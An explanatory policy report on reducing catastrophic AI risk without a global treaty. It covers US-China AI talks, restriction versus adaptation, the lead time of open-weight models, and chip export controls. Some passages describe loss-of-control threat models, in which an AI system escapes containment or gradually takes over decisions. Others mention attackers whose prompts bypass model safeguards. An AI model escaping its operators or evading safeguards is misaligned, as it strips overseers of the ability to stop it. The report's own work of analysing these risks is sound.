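# Reducing catastrophic AI risk without a worldwide agreement

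## Acting on AI risk without a worldwide agreement

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a disaster or help someone cause one. A binding worldwide agreement on what anyone may build would be one way to reduce that risk, but no such agreement exists. Many other measures, called non-global instruments, can be applied by one state, a group of states or a company without the consent of all others. For example, a state can restrict the export of AI chips, and a company can hold back a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

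### Harms and models

Catastrophic harm means mass death, economic damage on the scale of a major disaster, or a lasting loss of human or democratic control. Loss of control counts even if it kills nobody at first, because a society that can no longer vote out or switch off whatever governs it has also lost the means to correct its other mistakes. This definition excludes many serious harms. For example, people already use freely available models to make fake sexual images of real people, which do grave damage to individuals but are not catastrophic in this sense.

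A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model can stop being one when better models appear.

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the training process sets. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for abuse and cut customers off. It can also publish them, which makes the model "open-weight", meaning anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer cannot then recall the copies, and users can remove any safeguards it built in.

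### Three routes to harm

The first route is misuse for a biological or cyber attack, where a person or group who wants to do damage but lacks the skill gets some of it from a model. State hackers have already cut power to Ukrainian cities and damaged Iran's nuclear infrastructure without help from AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites these attacks and warns that AI could put similar ones within reach of small terrorist groups, which may be more willing than states to carry them out because they have less to fear from retaliation. AI could help such groups carry out biological attacks in the same way.

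People could also cause a catastrophe by using AI to manipulate politics or seize power outright. Someone could flood an election with faked recordings of candidates or false instructions on where to vote, perhaps tailored to each voter. Even people who believe none of it may stop trusting genuine recordings, which lets a politician dismiss real evidence as fake. More seriously, a small group could use AI to do the work of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a takeover would otherwise need.

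Loss of control, the last of the three, occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. This can happen fast, when a system escapes the environment meant to contain it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a slow version in which nobody intends any harm. Companies, ministries and armies hand over decisions one at a time because the AI looks cheaper or better. Its work becomes too complex for people to check, so they use other AI systems to audit it. By the time somebody objects, no one may be able to take the decisions back.

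The routes can overlap. A system that has escaped its operators might launch a cyberattack, and a group determined to seize power might start with one.

### What exists in late 2026

A worldwide regime against these harms would need common limits, such as a ceiling on the computing power used in training or a set of tests that every model must pass before release. Each party would need a way to verify that the others were complying, because a limit that nobody can verify mostly penalises the parties that respect it. The regime would also need penalties that a violator could not veto.

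The closest thing to international action on advanced AI is a set of understandings between the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The two sides kept export controls on chips out of those talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later, the Chinese commerce ministry said the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during their regular trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

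President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington the same week produced two commitments on AI. According to the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for communication about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House's version replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks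 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The two governments are further apart on wider rules. In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for joint discussion of "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for cooperation on safety and Trump turned down global regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Before the meeting, Bessent had said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and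 competition* (2026) reported. The plan included no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Shenzhen also produced an understanding on weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a looser phrase that would leave many smaller actions to machines. Eight days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). As of early December, it was not publicly clear whether the November round of the AI dialogue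 had gone ahead. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

This is much less than a worldwide regime would require. The published terms commit two governments to talk and to open a line of communication. They do not require either government, or any company in either country, to limit or delay the training of a model, test it before release, admit inspectors, or report specified incidents by a set deadline. They set no penalties, and no third country has joined. The talks did not suspend the rivalry either. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

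ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the September summit, but it quoted a more favorable reading from Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. He took the emphasis on working-level contacts as a sign that both sides want a more durable stability. A line of communication already in place would be useful if an AI system escaped control, but it would not replace a domestic emergency plan. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, the measures in place when the crisis arrives will be those adopted without a worldwide agreement.

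### Changing capabilities and adapting to them

Bernardi and colleagues usefully divide those measures into capability restrictions and adaptation. A capability restriction, which they call a "capability-modifying intervention", limits which AI capabilities are built or who can use them. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and changes something else in society so that the capability does less harm. They borrow the distinction from climate policy, where mitigation means emitting less carbon dioxide and adaptation means, for example, building higher sea walls.

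They argue that restrictions alone will work less and less well, not that restrictions are useless. Much of their case rests on the falling cost of training a model. Training GPT-3, a language model from the US company OpenAI, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. A rule that restricts models above a fixed level of capability therefore covers more actors each year, until regulators have to police individual citizens.

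Safeguards inside models also fail. Some developers leave them out, small teams can remove them cheaply once they have the weights, and users find prompts that get around them. Weights can also leak, as Meta's Llama model did within a week of being offered to researchers on request. Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. A model that refuses to discuss virology may frustrate a terrorist, but it will also frustrate students and scientists trying to fight a disease.

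This argument is weaker against a rule that applies only to the most capable models of the day, because few companies can build those at any given time. Bernardi and colleagues concede that such rules may stay feasible for longer. But a rule of this kind stops covering each dangerous capability as it falls behind the frontier and becomes cheaper, which is when more people can get it. The rule does provide time to adapt before then.

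Adaptation tends to be slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI changes much faster than cigarettes did. Some harms are irreversible, so adapting only after they first occur is too late. Adaptation also needs institutions that can spot a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep repeating that cycle resilience, though the term more commonly refers to a society's broader ability to resist harm, absorb it and recover.

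The framework is also a way to sort measures and think up new ones. It provides no evidence that any of them work, and its authors say they make no claims about the merits of the examples they list.

### A cyberattack on a hospital

Bernardi and colleagues trace every harm through the same five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm, and impact. To take a narrower version of their example of an attack on critical infrastructure, suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software (development). The model's weights leak (diffusion). A criminal group uses the model to break into the networks of a hospital and the utility that supplies its electricity (use). The power fails and staff lose access to patient records (initial harm). Surgeons stop operating, the hospital turns ambulances away, and some patients die (impact).

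A capability restriction acts on the first two steps. Adaptation comes in three kinds, one for each of the steps that remain.

Avoidance makes the attack less likely even though the group has the model. The hospital can deny attackers what they need, for instance by keeping staff names and addresses off the public internet so that they are harder to use in convincing fraudulent emails. Governments can deter attacks by agreeing to trace and prosecute attackers across borders. A penalty comes after the crime, but it counts as avoidance because the threat of it is meant to prevent the attack. That threat may not deter people at all if they expect to die or never to be caught.

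Defence means making an attack fail when it comes. The hospital's suppliers can use AI themselves to find and fix flaws before the criminals exploit them. Its managers can train staff to recognise fraudulent emails and limit each account to the systems its owner needs. If hospitals share information about intrusions, the next one attacked will know what happened in earlier attacks.

Remedy means dealing with the harm once the attack has succeeded. Backup generators keep the ventilators running, offline copies of the records let doctors continue working, and engineers who have rehearsed a restart restore power sooner. Compensation is also a remedy, although it only spreads the financial loss and can't help a patient who has died.

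These labels depend on which event one picks as the initial harm. The generator is a remedy if that harm is the failure of the grid, but a defence if it is a ward losing power. The choice makes little difference as long as it stays the same throughout the analysis. The scale of the harm matters more. Losing one hospital is not a catastrophe as defined above, but losing several hundred in a week could be, and some remedies would fail before losses reached that scale. For example, a neighbouring hospital can take in patients from one that has lost power, but not if it has lost power too.

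### Where the instruments act

The tools available to states and companies fall in order along the same chain, from the chips on which developers train and run models to the people who respond to an emergency.

| Where the instrument acts | Example | Step it interrupts | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls, checks on customers who rent computing power | Development | Restriction |
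| Developers | Legal duties to test models and guard their weights | Development, diffusion | Restriction |
| Users | Release to vetted customers only | Diffusion | Restriction |
| Physical or digital targets | Screening of DNA orders, repair of software | Use, initial harm | Adaptation (avoidance, defence) |
| Institutions | Protection of elections, human sign-off on grave decisions | Use, initial harm | Adaptation (avoidance, defence) |
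| Emergency response | Containment, restoration of services | Impact | Adaptation (remedy) |

A few instruments appear in two rows. Watermarking, for example, alters the product before release when a developer builds a hidden mark into everything its model generates, and it defends readers when a social media platform looks for that mark and labels the post.

Measures near the top of the table apply to many threats at once. A shortage of chips, for example, hampers a would-be bioterrorist's model and a would-be dictator's alike. But these measures depend on a few firms continuing to control the supply, and on governments being willing to press those firms. Measures lower down the table each address a narrower threat. Screening DNA orders does not protect a power grid, but a country can start screening without knowing who built the dangerous model or where.

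Loss of control fits the table least well because some versions of it involve no user. Vetting customers does not stop a system from acting on its own inside the company that built it. Reducing that risk is up to the developers, the institutions that decide how much authority to give a machine, and whoever has to shut it down.

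## How much risk a partial measure can remove

Each instrument in that table misses some routes to a catastrophe. On the routes it does reach it fails some of the time, and some of the people it stops will try another way. A simple formula puts these weaknesses together:

reduction in risk = coverage × effectiveness × (1 − displacement)

In the formula, coverage is the share of the routes to a harm that the measure reaches, with riskier routes counting for more. Effectiveness is the share of attempts on those routes that the measure stops. Displacement is the share of blocked actors who switch to a route the measure does not reach and succeed. The numbers are made up for illustration.

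Suppose 100 attacks would succeed if nobody did anything. A measure with coverage of 0.8 applies to 80 of them, and with effectiveness of 0.9 it stops 72. If displacement is 0.5, half of those 72 attackers find another way and succeed. The measure therefore reduces successful attacks by 36%, even though it stops 90% of the attacks it applies to.

Making the measure more effective on the routes it already covers adds little, since even perfect effectiveness would raise the reduction only to 40%. Halving displacement would raise it to 54%. Full coverage would raise it to 90%, because attackers would have no uncovered route to switch to and displacement would fall to zero. If displacement stayed the same, full coverage would add only nine points. This is why a chokepoint, a step that most routes to a harm must pass through and that few firms or agencies control, is so valuable.

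How many blocked attackers switch to another model depends on what else is available. If an equally good model is free to download, nearly all of them can switch, and restricting one company's product achieves almost nothing. If the alternative is much worse, many will give up or fail. Developers use a version of this argument to defend publishing a model, saying that similar ones are already available. The second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to what already exists, and warns that small increases can accumulate into a large one.

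A measure may cover a large share of the world's AI computing power without covering the same share of the risk. Since 2022, 72% of that computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A US rule on data centres could therefore apply to nearly three quarters of it, but anyone planning an attack could still download the best open-weight model, which was Chinese at the start of December 2026. The White House's voluntary framework has a similar gap, since it provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but reportedly does not extend to open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

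### Several measures at once

One way to compensate for a weak measure is to add others, an approach engineers call defence in depth. If three independent measures each remove 36% of the risk, about 26% of it remains (0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64).

The arithmetic holds only if attackers who get past one measure are as likely as any others to be stopped by the next. Suppose instead that 64 of 100 attackers are skilled enough to beat all three measures and the other 36 can't beat any. Each measure alone still removes 36% of the risk, but the second and third stop only people the first already stops, so 64% of the risk remains.

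Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. Bengio and colleagues give an example from New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flight delays continued because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

A company may train its closed model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second program that screens what users ask for, and ban customers who misuse it. All three safeguards can fail at once if the model's weights leak, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. A check on DNA orders or a hospital's backup generator would still work after such a leak.

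### Lead time

Many restrictions only delay the spread of a capability, because somebody is likely to eventually publish the weights of a model that has it. The lead time is the number of months between when a capability first appears in a restricted model and when it becomes freely available. Researchers can't observe it directly for every capability, so they usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights stay with the developer.

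In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. It compared them using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the day's gap.

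The size of the gap depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Every score has a margin of error, so the researchers re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs. If they had required it to have the higher score, the gap would have been six months. Their earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

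An average also hides how the gap changes over time. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

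For cyberattacks the gap seems to be wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts it at six to seven months. The top open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A few months earlier, AISI had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests on different models, so their figures don't show that the gap widened again between summer and autumn.

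Unreleased models make all of these gaps look smaller than they are. Each gap is measured from when a closed model is public and has published test scores, but by then its developer may have been using it, or something better, for months. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to selected defenders in March and sells it to everyone in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured gap is four months, but the true lead is seven. Defenders had only five months to use the model, and an unreleased model gives the public no head start if nobody outside the company can work with it.

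Epoch AI says its estimate may also be low because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions. Their developers plausibly tune them harder to the public ones. AISI may have erred slightly in the other direction and underrated the open-weight models it tested, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Falling training costs can shorten the lead time, because more organisations can then afford to train a model and only one of them has to publish its weights. Running models is also getting cheaper. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. On tasks that both models solved every time, the closed model Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, would have cost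 $0.28 at advertised prices. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. An attacker can then run such a model without a data centre or an account with anyone who operates one.

Developers can also catch up by training on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. They send the stronger model many questions and train their own model to imitate its answers. This lets them skip some of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. A company that sells access to its best model therefore also gives its competitors training material. Limiting access to vetted customers should slow distillation, but it would also keep out ordinary users.

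### What a delay is worth

Lead time reduces risk only if defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and defenders start repairing the affected systems on the day the model appears in restricted form. Suppose too that the share still unrepaired after *t* months is exp(−*t*/τ), where a smaller τ (tau) means faster repair. If τ is six months, a lead time of three months leaves 61% of the affected systems exposed when the capability becomes freely available, and six months leaves 37%.

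| Lead time | τ = 6 months | τ = 3 months | τ = 6, repairs start two months late | τ = 6, a fifth of systems never repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 61% | 37% | 85% | 69% |
| 6 months | 37% | 14% | 51% | 49% |

Only the ratio of *t* to τ matters in the basic case, so repairing twice as fast reduces exposure as much as doubling the lead time. Faster repair may also be easier to arrange, since a government can help its own hospitals but can't tell a foreign developer when to publish. Starting repairs two months into a three-month delay leaves 85% exposed. If nobody repairs anything, a delay of any length has no benefit. The curve simplifies real patching, which varies a great deal between organisations.

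This idea has had one real trial. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August, which Fasano and colleagues say has similarly strong cyber abilities. At first only selected security partners had access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but the weights are now widely available. The restriction on Mythos therefore gave defenders a lead of roughly four or five months, though GLM-5.3 may still trail Mythos on harder targets.

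Finding 10,000 flaws also does not repair them. A published fix can even help an attacker who reads it before users have installed it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to break into the Firefox browser for about $1,000.

There were so many disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in October that people began calling it "Black October", and emergency responders were under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to repair the internet. That may be right, but disclosures could have jumped because defenders searched harder, because attackers found more vulnerabilities, or both, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

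### Rules that reach across borders

A state can raise its coverage without anyone else's consent if foreign companies want its customers. It can set conditions a foreign company must meet before selling a model to its residents, even though it has no power to tell the company how to build that model abroad. The company weighs the cost of complying against the income from that market. This gives the rule extraterritorial reach, meaning it affects conduct outside the state's borders. When the European Union (EU) sets the rule, people often call this the Brussels effect.

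How far an EU rule affects products outside Europe depends on whether companies can vary those products by country. A safety test takes place once, before release, so if a company tests a model for Europe, users elsewhere get the same tested model. If a company can switch a feature on and off by country, it can limit that feature to Europe, although a company that watermarks its model's output to obey EU law may find it simpler to do so worldwide.

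There is some sign of this pull. The American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, as have Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral AI. Signatories commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. The code is not binding, and Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess its effect on resilience.

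Conditions on market access only influence companies that value the market enough to comply. A small country may find that companies would rather leave. Rules attached to sales do not reach a foreign army or a company that uses a powerful model only internally. Open-weight models are even harder to control. The EU could bar European businesses from using one and press hosting sites to take it down, but a criminal could get a copy elsewhere. Market access works best on companies with customers and a reputation to lose, which leaves out many of the people a government most wants to stop.

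### Evidence that a measure works

It is much easier to show that a measure exists than that it reduces harm. A government can point to a law, or a company to a policy, without showing that anybody follows it. Proof that people follow it does not show that the measure blocks real attempts to cause harm. Even a measure that blocks many attempts may not reduce harm, if the people it blocks succeed some other way.

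In the first example above, the measure blocked 72 attacks and prevented 36. An agency that counted blocked attacks would have reported twice the true benefit, because that count leaves out displacement. To find the real figure, the agency would need to know what the blocked attackers did next, or compare places with the measure to similar places without it.

In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues simulated attackers who used simple tricks to get past a model's safeguards. The tricks worked on GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time and never on the Claude models with safeguards. This is evidence that Claude's safeguards block attempts, although Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's. The tests do not show that the safeguards reduce the number of attacks, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can download GLM-5.3.

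It is also hard to tell whether a measure works because catastrophes are rare. If the chance of one were 2% a year, a decade would pass without a catastrophe 82% of the time. Even a measure that halved the annual risk would raise that only to 90%, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the measure worked. Researchers instead have to study smaller incidents, near misses, exercises and tests, and then argue that the results apply to much worse events.

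Even that sort of evidence is thin for measures that build resilience. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested" and find little concrete evidence that most of them work against AI-related harms. They consider some fairly mature, such as the procedures organisations follow after a cyberattack, and others still at an early stage, such as software that detects AI-generated content. There have been isolated successes, such as in 2025, when Google's Big Sleep, an AI tool that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one.

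The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, and AISI offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. Bengio and colleagues consider the known sums small beside total investment in AI, and a pledge is evidence only that a programme exists. They suggest testing measures on a small scale, evaluating them, and continuing to measure results once they are in use. They also want better incident reporting, without which nobody can tell whether harm is rising or falling.

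The untested measures may still help, because most of them come from experience with older dangers, such as ordinary hacking and natural epidemics, and some of that experience should carry over. An offline copy of a hospital's records is as useful after an attack planned by an AI as after one planned by a person. Training staff to spot fraudulent emails by their clumsy wording is less likely to keep working, because a language model can write fluent ones.

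## Export controls on AI chips and checks on cloud customers

Chips are a chokepoint in AI development because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and each step in making them depends on a handful of companies. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the AI chips sold outside China. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Only ASML in the Netherlands sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that manufacturers use to print the finest circuits.

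The US government uses export controls on AI chips to limit the computing power available to China. It can block exports from its own territory and also claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. TSMC may therefore need an American licence to send a chip from Taiwan to China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security widened this claim in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

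The controls still depend on allies. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for the better machines of the previous generation. Japan, whose companies supply much of the other equipment, restricted 23 types of equipment the same year. Taiwan put the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC on its own control list in 2025. South Korea matters mostly for its memory chips, and American rules limit what Samsung and SK Hynix can sell to China. If the Dutch government lifted its restrictions, Chinese factories could eventually make better chips even if the United States tightly controlled Nvidia's exports.

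### From performance threshold to enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). This is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the most restricted category, so exporting either of these to China requires a licence.

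Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse such a licence. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then allowed case-by-case review, under set conditions, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. These limits include the H200 but exclude the B200.

To ship, for example, 10,000 H200 chips to an internet company in Shanghai, Nvidia must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. Its total H200 shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm that the chips perform as declared. The buyer must check the identity of anyone who will use the chips remotely, and Nvidia must list the remote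 users who have ties to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other places. The Bureau of Industry and Security and other agencies then decide whether to approve the sale.

This route is open only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of refusal still applies if the chips come from a third country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad.

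An exporter therefore has to find out who owns its customer as well as where the customer is. Guidance from 31 May 2026 confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they operate, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). From 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, the bureau suspended a separate ownership rule, which extends its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Federal Register, 2025). That rule now applies again unless the bureau extended the suspension.

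Enforcement mostly comes after the chips have left, so prosecutions may deter later smuggling but don't recover the chips. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *Several US cybersecurity companies support a bill to prevent AI chip smuggling* (2026, in Chinese), which relays reporting by the US broadcaster NBC.

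### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could get around the ban on buying chips by renting them in another country. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. The bureau repeated that view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company even if Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell that company the same chips.

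A new rule that took effect on 19 November leaves much of the old interpretation in place and controls the chips instead. Exporters now need a licence if they know chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers later transfers and changes of use, so a data centre cannot simply import chips for other customers and then switch them to a Chinese one. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

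Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. That is far too few to train a frontier model, so any serious attempt would exceed the threshold. But the threshold applies to each data centre, or to each group of linked ones, so a company could rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites and stay below it. Splitting chips up like this makes it hard to train a large model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly. It is much less of an obstacle to running many copies of a finished model.

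The rule's use of the word "know" is another weakness, since a customer can hide behind a shell company. The rule also appears to cover only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it would not stop a data centre in Virginia from renting to a Chinese customer.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The repeal removes a control on exporting model weights as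 well as chips.

### The size of the leaks

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and Grunewald and Fist had to infer the total from evidence such as reported cases.

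Individual cases suggest the number could be large. The $2.5 billion of servers in the March indictment would contain about 60,000 chips if they cost $40,000 per chip, though prosecutors still have to prove the charges. Another company, Megaspeed, reportedly arranged $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, and Johnson writes that some of those chips may have gone to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the Megaspeed investigation and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it.

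Chinese companies can also legally buy AI chips made in China, which American controls on finished chips cannot prevent. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He did not explain how the government had reached this estimate. Counting chips also overstates Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's best chips are much faster. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the total computing power of the chips each company makes. He projected that Huawei's total would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026. The 2026 figure would be too low if Chinese factories have improved faster than he expected.

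China also has stockpiles. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips, ordered through intermediaries. Manufacturers must now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and the November rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption. But tighter rules on new orders don't remove the silicon Huawei already has. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that the May guidance also didn't force legitimate data centre operators to stop using chips already installed.

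Even with these leaks, the United States has a large advantage in hardware. Epoch AI's figures imply that the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. The gap in what each country's companies can use is probably smaller, because Chinese companies rent chips abroad and smuggled chips are easy to miss.

### Checking locations and customers

A location check would make smuggling harder to hide. In the most demanding version, a trusted server sends a coded message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would therefore rule out Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but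 that only makes the chip look more distant.

The smuggler could still try to extract the secret code that identifies the chip and use it to send replies from somewhere else, or could keep the chip offline. The missing replies would alert investigators, but the chip would keep working unless the manufacturer had also built in a way to disable it.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of check on exported AI chips, which could be an exchange of signals, an inspection or a declaration by the company that has the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking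 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology themselves.

The bill's effectiveness would depend largely on which kind of check the Commerce Department chose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's March text allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips to replace those missing from the racks. The text also gives the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, and chips sold before then could be exported without being subject to it.

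A chip in Malaysia passes a location check even if its only user is in Shanghai, so cloud companies need to check their customers too. The conditions for H200 sales and the November rule both require some customer checks, but only in connection with restricted chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report some large training runs. That would help with the data centre in Virginia if the companies checked who owns and controls each customer as well as the name on the account.

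| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips going to China | In force |
| Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | In force since January 2026 |
| Licences for chips used to serve Chinese cloud customers abroad | In force since 19 November 2026 |
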